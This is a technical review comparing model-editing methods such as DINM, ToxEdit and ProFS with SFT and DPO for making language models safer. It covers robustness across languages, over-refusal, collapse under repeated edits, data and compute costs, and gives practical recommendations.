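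The researchers used one random order of edits. They argue that a robust method should not depend on a lucky order, so a single failure is informative. Llama2-7B's success is weaker evidence, because the model might have done worse with another order or another ten items.

### Edits in nine languages

Dong and colleagues ran the multilingual tests in English, Spanish, French, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. They first edited and tested each model in the same language. Only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently. DINM was much less effective in the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral-8B less safe in some languages. FT-M was generally weaker than DINM and made models less safe in several cases.

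They then edited the models in English and tested them in the other eight languages. Most of the safety gained in English did not carry over, and Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the main exception. Two annotators checked some of the answers from this model. The table shows how many of 100 answers they judged unsafe:

| Method | Language of the edit | Language of the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
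| DINM | English | English | 88 | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 90 | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 90 | 2 |
| FT-M | English | English | 88 | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 90 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 90 | 41 |

With FT-M, an English edit improved the model's safety in Chinese far more than a Chinese edit did. This is unexpected under the hypothesis the researchers were testing, that an edit mainly affects the language it is made in. However, the table counts only unsafe answers, and FT-M can make Qwen2-7B repetitive, so some of the difference may come from broken answers.

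Compared with the human annotators, the automatic judge slightly understated the benefit of DINM in English. It counted 84 unsafe answers before the edit and 7 afterwards, while the annotators counted 88 and 3. Nobody measured the judge's accuracy in Bengali and Hindi, where many edits did badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash translated the prompts and judged the answers, so a weakness in one of these languages could have affected both the translations and the judgements.

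The study is good evidence that editing can fail in these ways, but its samples of 10, 50 or 100 items are too small to establish how often. It has no SFT arm, so it cannot show whether fine-tuned models would have broken down less under the same tests. It counts failures only on harmful prompts, so it does not measure over-refusal.

### Ordinary requests

*Adaptive Detoxification* fills that last gap with a measure called defence locality. The researchers give a model the same harmless requests before and after an edit, and a small language model rates how similar the two answers are in meaning. In the table, 100 means the answers have the same meaning. The fluency scores also come from harmless requests.

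| Measure | Version | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence locality | DINM | 3.92 | 13.55 | 66.16 |
| Defence locality | ToxEdit | 95.36 | 98.02 | 94.62 |
| Fluency | Original | 7.89 | 7.66 | 7.41 |
| Fluency | DINM | 1.20 | 3.43 | 6.69 |
| Factual questions | Original | 64.83 | 55.15 | 59.18 |
| Factual questions | DINM | 62.98 | 53.37 | 59.57 |

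After editing with DINM, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave safe answers to 99.4% of harmful prompts on average across the four forms of defence generalisation, but its answers to harmless requests had almost nothing in common with those it gave before editing. Its fluency score was 1.20, which is what an answer would get if it cycled between two or three phrases. When asked what to eat when ill, the edited model apologised, declined to answer and then kept repeating the apology. When asked about the differences between two programming languages, the edited LLaMA2-7B-Chat called the question unreasonable.

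LLaMA3's score on factual questions fell by less than two points, which was almost no warning of the problem. This is possibly because such tests need only short answers, so a model can score well on them and still be unable to write a paragraph. A developer who checked only safety and factual knowledge would have approved this model.

Defence locality is also an imperfect measure, because it gives low scores to useful answers that differ from the original and does not distinguish refusals from nonsense. A high score may mean only that the edit changed the model very little. FT-L, which fine-tunes one layer, scored 95.40 on Mistral, but the edited model answered 20% of harmful prompts safely, about the same as before.

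ToxEdit's high scores are a poor measure of its edit, because its detector keeps most ordinary requests away from the edited matrix. Without the detector, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's defence locality was only 6.71 and its fluency fell from 8.07 to 2.47, so the edit alone was about as destructive as DINM's. ToxEdit trains the matrix for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.0005, the same settings that made Llama3-8B repeat itself in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

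These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the detector makes mistakes. Suppose that a fraction *f* of harmless requests goes through the edited matrix and scores 6.71 on average, while the rest get exactly the same answers as before:

$$100(1 - f) + 6.71f = 95.36$$

This gives an *f* of about 5%. With the detector trained on prompts from other sources, defence locality was about 65, which implies that the detector misdirected more than a third of harmless requests. People who made those requests would have received a refusal or a loop of repeated text.

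### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

After safety training of any kind, a model may refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*). Tests of ordinary ability often miss this over-refusal. Two defences examined in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) made models refuse less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, by 8 and 16 percentage points.

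Editing can have a much larger effect. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, set selected rows of the weight matrices in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct to zero to make the model refuse more. It then refused 82% to 95% of harmful prompts about hate and crime, but at most 8% of the harmless prompts paired with them. The last figure is low partly because the researchers chose settings that kept it to 10% or less. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate test of over-refusal, wrong refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell by 22 to 34 percentage points.

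For medical and legal harms, the method had to remove more rows. When it removed about 10% of the rows, the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems, and its score on a general knowledge exam dropped by about 45 points. A single large edit can therefore seriously damage a model.

A model can become safer without refusing many more harmless requests. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports an edit that raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's average safety score from 49.9% to 88.1%, while wrong refusals on OR-Bench rose only from 60.1% to 66.4%. But the original model already refused most of those harmless requests, so it had less room to get worse.

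### Damage from repeated edits

Most research on long sequences of edits concerns facts, such as the name of a country's president. Factual edits are narrower than detoxification, and models usually withstand more of them, but the breakdown can look similar. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical facts, LLaMA models produced random punctuation after repeated edits with MEMIT. AlphaEdit, a later method, preserved most general abilities after 100 edits. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) found that after successive edits with MEMIT, ROME and two other methods, code-writing models solved almost none of the test problems, and one model only repeated the programming keyword "def".

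An edited model can break down suddenly as edits accumulate. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 in batches of 100. The model was stable at first, deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits and had almost completely collapsed by 2,000. A developer who stopped testing after the first few hundred edits would have found no problem.

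To explain the collapse, the researchers split each weight matrix into independent components, each of which converts one input pattern into one output pattern. The strongest components mattered most for general ability. A set with only 5% of the total strength recovered about 63% of the model's performance on language tests. The strongest components were also the most fragile, and repeated edits gradually turned them away from their original directions. When the researchers removed the part of each edit that touched these components, models remained much more stable in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

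*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the damage to growth in the weights and proves upper limits on that growth for three kinds of editing method. If each edit ignores earlier ones, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit protects earlier ones, the limit grows with the logarithm of that number, reaching about ten times its initial value after 10,000 edits. The paper's own method always produces the same weights as making all the edits so far in a single joint edit, and its limit stays constant.

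In the experiments, methods of the first kind typically failed after a few hundred edits and those of the second kind after thousands. With the new method, Qwen3-8B still gave the intended answer for 91.3% of the edited facts after 10,000 edits. Its score on a general knowledge exam was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000. But on one of the two datasets, the model kept its original answer to only 8.8% of unrelated prompts, so an exam score can stay steady while many other answers change.

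Some of the damage comes from making edits one at a time. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, used FT-M to teach LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 facts. When they trained the model on each fact until it was learned before moving to the next, later facts overwrote earlier ones, and the model retained 75.3% of the facts. When they instead went through the whole set several times, as in ordinary fine-tuning, it retained 99.7%. Averaging the updates over small groups of facts also preserved much more of the model's general ability. When they also chose better weights to update, their method sustained 100,000 edits.

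These repairs might also help with detoxification, but none of the four studies of factual edits tested them on refusals. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, problems appeared within ten edits rather than after hundreds or thousands, probably because a detoxifying edit is meant to change responses to a huge range of prompts, whereas a factual edit should change only a few answers. Wang and colleagues left joint and successive edits with DINM to future work.

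### The order of the checks

Every check should use the edited copy that the developer plans to release, with the original model as a comparison. The cheapest checks come first, so that a bad edit fails early:

1. Count unsafe answers. Test harmful questions and wrappings that played no part in the edit or in the choice of its settings, and have people read some of the answers that the judge passed.

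2. Count repetitive answers in the same output and add them to the unsafe ones. If a weaker edit produces fewer failures in total, use that one, even if its safety score is lower. A repetition detector misses other kinds of nonsense, so the people reading the answers should look for those too.

3. Test ordinary requests. These should include everyday instructions that need an answer of a paragraph or more, as well as harmless requests with alarming words. Count refusals and broken answers separately, because a similarity score combines them. If the method uses a detector, also count how many harmless requests it sends to the edited weights.

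4. Make all the planned edits to one copy, in several different orders, and repeat the first three checks after each edit. Save every version, so that it is possible to go back to the last one that passed. If all the examples are available from the start, try training on them together as well.

5. Repeat the checks in every language the model will serve, with a fluent speaker reading a sample of the answers. If an English edit does not carry over to a language, an edit in that language may help, but it counts as a further edit and the model has to pass the fourth check again.

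## Fine-tuning and editing side by side

Wang and colleagues tested SFT, DPO and their editing method, DINM, on the same harmful prompts, and DINM produced the highest share of safe answers in both models. The methods also differed in ways that have little to do with editing. For example, DINM adds a safety instruction to every request, and that instruction could account for most of its lead.

### The published comparison

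The comparison used the benchmark's SafeEdit_test_ALL file, which is meant for testing both kinds of method, according to a copy of the dataset's page in Hugging Face's *SafeEdit bucket*. The table gives the share of the file's adversarial prompts that each model answered safely.

| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.41% | 70.74% | 77.28% | 87.37% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 45.55% | 82.47% | 91.85% | 94.48% |

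DINM beat SFT by 17 points in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and by 12 in Mistral. Its lead over DPO was smaller, at 10 points in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and just under 3 in Mistral.

Nearly all the scores for the original and SFT models equal a whole number of answers out of 270, which suggests that the file has 270 adversarial prompts. If the results for different prompts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two methods would be about 4 to 7 points. DINM's lead over SFT is larger than that, but its lead over DPO in Mistral could easily be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because many prompts use the same wrapping.

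The paper also reports two different average scores for DINM on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, 92.20 in one table and 88.23 in another. SFT averaged 81.30 over bare and adversarial prompts. If both DINM figures are averages over the same two kinds of prompt, DINM leads SFT by about 11 points using the first figure and about 7 using the second.

Editing had a clearer advantage in preserving what Mistral knew:

| Factual questions | Original | SFT | DINM |
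|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 55.15 | 54.63 | 53.37 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 51.24 | 10.25 | 47.53 |

Summarisation shows a different pattern. Mistral's score rose after SFT, while LLaMA2-7B-Chat's fell from 22.29 to 20.22 after DINM. DINM also lowered LLaMA2-7B-Chat's fluency score, but fluency is a poor measure for ranking methods that teach a model to give short refusals.

### How much the safety instruction contributes

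Unlike SFT and DPO, DINM adds an instruction to the user's prompt. Unless Wang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models the same instruction, they are crediting editing with the effect of an instruction that any method could use.

They measured the instruction's effect only on the standard test set, where LLaMA2-7B-Chat started from a much lower score. One way to compare results across the two sets is to calculate what share of the original model's unsafe answers each method removed:

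$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{safe after} - \text{safe before}}{100 - \text{safe before}}$$

For LLaMA2-7B-Chat with SFT, this is (70.74 − 47.41) / (100 − 47.41), or 44%. The table gives the same calculation for all the results on prompts where both the question and the wrapping were new.

| Method | Test set | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SafeEdit_test_ALL | 44% | 68% |
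| DPO | SafeEdit_test_ALL | 57% | 85% |
| Full DINM | SafeEdit_test_ALL | 76% | 90% |
| Full DINM | Standard | 72% | 88% |
| DINM without the instruction | Standard | 39% | 23% |
| Instruction without an edit | Standard | 43% | 51% |

Full DINM removed similar shares on the two sets, so comparing across them seems reasonable. Without the instruction, DINM did slightly worse than SFT in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and far worse in Mistral. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the instruction alone did about as well as SFT on 4,050 examples.

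These shares are rough. Wang and colleagues published two starting scores for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and using the higher one lowers SFT's share to 39%, the same as DINM's without the instruction. The instruction might also help a fine-tuned model less than it helped the original, since a model that already refuses more has less room to improve. Running SFT and DPO with the instruction added would be an easy way to find out. Until someone does, the published scores are weak evidence that changing a few chosen weights is more robust than fine-tuning.

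ToxEdit, which trains a copy of one matrix and uses a detector to send harmful prompts to that copy, also relies on a safety instruction, though less heavily. *Adaptive Detoxification* reports that leaving the instruction out of the detector's training data lowered LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's share of safe answers to prompts with a new question and a new wrapping from 98.74% to 88.63%. The similarity between its answers to harmless requests before and after the edit also fell, from 95.36 to 74.79, so the instruction helped the detector with both harmful and harmless prompts.

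### Other differences between SFT and DINM

DINM penalizes changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question, and SFT had no such penalty. This difference can't explain why Mistral kept its factual knowledge after editing, because removing the penalty hardly changed Mistral's score.

The size of the change is a likelier explanation. DINM trained one matrix for ten steps on one harmful prompt, while SFT adjusted every weight using 4,050. Because the number of weights and the number of examples changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Two more runs would help to do so:

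| Weights trained | One example | 4,050 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One value matrix | DINM | A useful missing run |
| All weights | A useful missing run | SFT |

If training one matrix on all 4,050 examples preserved Mistral's knowledge, a developer could limit the damage from SFT by training fewer weights and still use all the data. If it did just as much damage, the cause would be the data, which consisted entirely of refusals. All four runs would need the same safety instruction and the same protection for ordinary requests.

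The safety scores also count repetitive nonsense as safe, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DINM can produce it. Assuming SFT produced no broken answers, DINM's lead would disappear if 19% of its supposedly safe answers were broken in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, or 13% in Mistral. Edited models often exceeded both figures in Dong and colleagues' tests, although the settings sometimes differed from those of Wang and colleagues. A fair comparison would therefore count both unsafe and broken answers as failures for every method.

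The comparison also did not test whether careful human labelling is worth its cost, because GPT-4 wrote most of SafeEdit's safe answers. SFT on human-written answers might have performed better or worse.

### Editing methods differ widely

DINM's results are weak evidence about editing in general. *Adaptive Detoxification* compared four editing methods on SafeEdit's standard test set. FT-L fine-tunes one layer, and WISE stores its changes separately from the original weights. The figures measure safe answers to prompts with both a new question and a new wrapping.

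| Method | LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.43% | 21.15% | 17.82% |
| FT-L | 93.81% | 38.81% | 10.51% |
| WISE | 80.30% | 62.38% | 20.45% |
| DINM | 99.78% | 77.54% | 81.85% |
| ToxEdit | 98.74% | 99.70% | 99.85% |

FT-L worked well in LLaMA3 but made Mistral slightly less safe. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, it removed 22% of unsafe answers and WISE removed 52%, compared with 44% for SFT on the other test set. The choice of editing method, and of the model to edit, can therefore matter more than the choice between editing and fine-tuning. Even the weaker scores may overstate safety, because the researchers note that the evaluation counts meaningless repetition as safe. In one example, models edited with FT-L and WISE answered a malicious prompt with such repetition.

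ToxEdit has the highest scores overall, but they are due in large part to its detector. A program that recognises harmful prompts this reliably could return a fixed refusal without using the edited matrix. A developer could also put the same detector in front of a fine-tuned model. *Adaptive Detoxification* compares ToxEdit only with other editing methods, so it doesn't show whether either arrangement would work as well.

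ToxEdit also slightly lowered LLaMA2-7B-Chat's summarisation score, from 22.29 to 19.37, just below its score after DINM. ToxEdit's other scores do not show this decline. The researchers suspect that the model refused some requests in the general ability tests. They have tried the method only on models with seven or eight billion parameters, and they report that the edited models still sometimes repeat sentences.

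### Comparisons with equal data

Uppaal and colleagues tested editing's data requirements more fairly by giving ProFS and DPO the same 500 pairs in two experiments. ProFS was better at reducing toxicity in GPT-2 medium and at teaching Mistral-7B general preferences. The Mistral data were again largely synthetic, because GPT-4 had written the preferred answers.

They also found that fine-tuning can damage a model less than SFT on SafeEdit damaged Mistral-7B-v0.1. The table shows average scores on seven tests of general ability before and after each method reduced toxicity. ProFS used 500 pairs here and DPO used 2,000.

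| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.23 | 65.32 | 63.59 |
| Mistral-7B, already fine-tuned on instructions | 63.59 | 63.66 | 63.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 51.57 | 51.55 | 51.80 |
| GPT-J 6B | 51.92 | 52.46 | 52.48 |

These models were fine-tuned with DPO using low-rank adapters, and training stopped once the loss on held-out data no longer improved. Both choices limit how far a model can drift from the original model. The models also learned to avoid offensive wording in ordinary text, which is a smaller change than learning to refuse requests.

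A third kind of method, DExperts, lowered toxicity most. It adjusts word probabilities while a model is writing and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In GPT-2 medium, it reduced toxicity to 13.87%, about half the level that ProFS reached. KTO, an alternative to DPO, reduced toxicity only to 41.13%. Uppaal and colleagues rate DExperts worse for fluency, and it needs more data and slows down every answer. A developer who cares mainly about offensive wording and can accept slower answers might reasonably choose DExperts over DPO or ProFS.

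#### Where DPO and ProFS overlap

Uppaal and colleagues also examined whether DPO and ProFS change the weights in similar directions. They calculated the gradient *G* for DPO's first training step, which determines how each value matrix would change. They then measured how much of it lies within the directions that ProFS removes:

$$r = \frac{\lVert P G \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

Here *P* keeps only the part of a matrix that lies along the toxic directions, and the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. If the whole gradient lay along those directions, *r* would be 1.

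The overlap was substantially greater than for random matrices, especially in later layers, and it grew when the researchers calculated the gradient from more pairs. They attribute this to noise, since DPO averages over the pairs and needs many of them before the irrelevant differences cancel, whereas ProFS extracts the main directions at once. They describe ProFS as similar to a denoised version of a single DPO step.

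This result concerns only the first step of DPO and only offensive wording, but it is hard to reconcile with a sharp distinction in which fine-tuning hides harmful weights and editing removes them. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats that distinction, citing Wang and colleagues, and attributes DINM's greater effect to permanent changes in the model's parameters. But SFT and DPO also change the parameters permanently, whereas methods such as DExperts act only while the model generates text.

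### The data each method needs

*Adaptive Detoxification* lists less dependence on data among the advantages of editing over SFT and DPO. That is true of some editing methods and much less so of ToxEdit itself:

| Method | Data in the main experiment | Smaller amounts that had an effect |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4,050 prompts with safe answers, built from 270 questions | 100 to 1,000 examples in other studies |
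| DPO | The same prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer | 500 pairs for offensive wording |
| DINM | One prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer, and one ordinary question | None possible |
| ProFS | 500 toxic and non-toxic pairs | 50 pairs, with some effect from 5 |
| ToxEdit | One prompt with a safe answer, and 6,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless | 1,000 labelled prompts |

The entries in the table require different kinds of work. SFT data needs a good answer to each prompt, while ToxEdit's detector needs only a yes-or-no label. ProFS needs closely matched texts, which are easy to produce for insults and harder to produce for criminal instructions. The detector can also work with less data than the table shows. When the researchers reduced the number of prompts but kept two harmful ones for every harmless one, its performance declined only slightly.

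The figure of 4,050 examples for SFT partly reflects how Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit. They did not report how SFT would have performed with 100 or 500 of those examples, so comparing 4,050 with one exaggerates how much data fine-tuning requires. One example is also a low estimate for DINM. The damage to Mistral's factual knowledge depended on which example the researchers chose, so a careful developer would try several and keep the best edit.

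Every method also needs labels to check the result, which the table leaves out. SafeEdit's classifier alone depended on 1,800 expert labels. Choosing the strength of an edit takes further judgements. Trying all 75 combinations of the learning rates and step counts that Dong and colleagues considered, with 50 prompts each, would produce 3,750 answers for a single model and method. Each answer must be judged for both safety and repetition. An automatic judge makes this practical, but people still have to check a sample. A developer who starts with nothing could easily need more labelled material for testing than for the edit itself.

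### Memory and computing time

Training a weight takes far more memory than storing it. In a common set-up, each weight takes two bytes to store and about 14 more to train. The extra bytes hold the gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that set the size of the next step.

LLaMA2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, so storing them takes 13.4 gigabytes (GB) of memory and training them all takes about 107 GB. DINM trains only 45 million of them, which adds 0.6 GB to the 13.4 GB needed for storage. Both totals exclude the intermediate results from the text being processed. DINM also uses less memory for these, because it traces errors back only as far as the edited layer, which in LLaMA2-7B-Chat is always one of the last four.

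LoRA adapters give fine-tuning much the same advantage. Measurements from zjunlp, the group behind the editing toolkit EasyEdit, suggest that the choice of method matters more than whether people call it editing or fine-tuning. The figures are for LLaMA2-7B with the toolkit's default settings.

| Method | How it works | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| FT | Fine-tunes existing weights | 60 GB |
| MEND | Uses an additional network to make the edit | 46 GB |
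| MEMIT | Locates and edits facts | 33 GB |
| ROME | Locates and edits facts | 31 GB |
| AdaLoRA | Fine-tunes low-rank adapters | 29 GB |

AdaLoRA needed slightly less memory than ROME and less than half as much as FT. These measurements come from editing tasks, so the 60 GB figure is not an estimate for SFT of the whole model on SafeEdit. The table does not cover DINM. ProFS needs no gradients, so its memory use should be close to that of running the model. ToxEdit makes the deployed model slightly larger because it must store a second copy of one matrix, which takes about 90 megabytes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

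Editing also takes less time. zjunlp advertises edits that take around five seconds, whereas fine-tuning with QLoRA took 90 minutes in the R1-ACT study. Ninety minutes is a long time during an attack but negligible in a project that takes weeks.

Evaluation can use up the compute that editing saves. SafeEdit's standard procedure makes a new edit for each of its 1,350 test items, which takes 13,500 training steps at ten steps per edit. Dong and colleagues limited their multilingual tests to 100 items because editing models one item at a time took so much compute. A developer who plans to release a single edited model needs fewer edits than a researcher does, but still has to test each candidate as thoroughly as a fine-tuned model.

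### Choosing a method for the job

Fine-tuning suits a broad harm policy better than editing does. Such a policy has to cover many kinds of request and specify what the model should still answer, and one example of a refusal can't convey those exceptions. A fine-tuning set can contain hundreds of examples, including harmless requests that look dangerous. Pan, Tian and colleagues argue in *WALKSAFE* that model editing generalises poorly to unseen harms because each change has a particular target, whereas training on diverse data aims at safety in general. DINM's results across SafeEdit's nine categories count against that argument, because an edit for one kind of harm made models refuse the others. But refusing everything that resembles an attack is only part of a policy, and Dong and colleagues found that most models got worse as edits accumulated.

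DPO scored higher than SFT in both models on SafeEdit_test_ALL. A developer who already has an unsafe answer for each prompt should therefore consider running DPO after SFT.

Editing makes most sense when a developer has to fix a newly discovered attack quickly and has only one example of it. Changing the instruction in the prompt is even faster and easy to reverse, and in Mistral it worked better than the edit alone. If the instruction isn't enough, a small edit can serve as a temporary fix until the next round of fine-tuning, which should include the new attack. Starting that round from the unedited model keeps edits from accumulating.

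When data is scarce, the best method depends on what the model has to learn. ProFS is well suited to reducing offensive wording because it works with 50 pairs and tolerates swapped labels. For harmful requests, a model that already knows how to refuse may need only a small fine-tuning set, though the set should include harmless prompts to prevent over-refusal. A base model that has never learned to refuse needs hundreds of examples. DINM made Mistral-7B-v0.1 refuse with one example, but that result depended heavily on the added instruction.

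Editing is harder to recommend for multilingual models, since only one combination of model and method held up across the nine languages that Dong and colleagues tested. They consider detoxifying each language separately infeasible at scale, and their results show that repeated edits can quickly damage a model. Some editing methods also lose the advantage of needing little data. The researchers left out MEND and another method, Ext-Sub, partly because training the extra components would often have taken substantial amounts of multilingual data. English-only fine-tuning doesn't reliably carry over to other languages either, but a developer can mix examples from all the languages in one training run.

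| Job | Start with | When to change course |
|---|---|---|
| Broad policy | SFT on varied harmful and harmless requests, followed by DPO if unsafe answers are available | If general ability falls, train adapters or add more ordinary requests |
| Urgent single fix | A safety instruction, then one small edit if necessary | If a second attack appears, fine-tune the unedited model on both |
| Little data, offensive wording | ProFS with 50 to 500 pairs | If ordinary text suffers, remove fewer directions |
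| Little data, harmful requests | SFT with adapters on a small set that includes harmless requests | If the model has never learned to refuse, collect several hundred examples |
| Many languages | SFT on examples in every language the model will serve | If one language remains weak, add examples in that language and train again |
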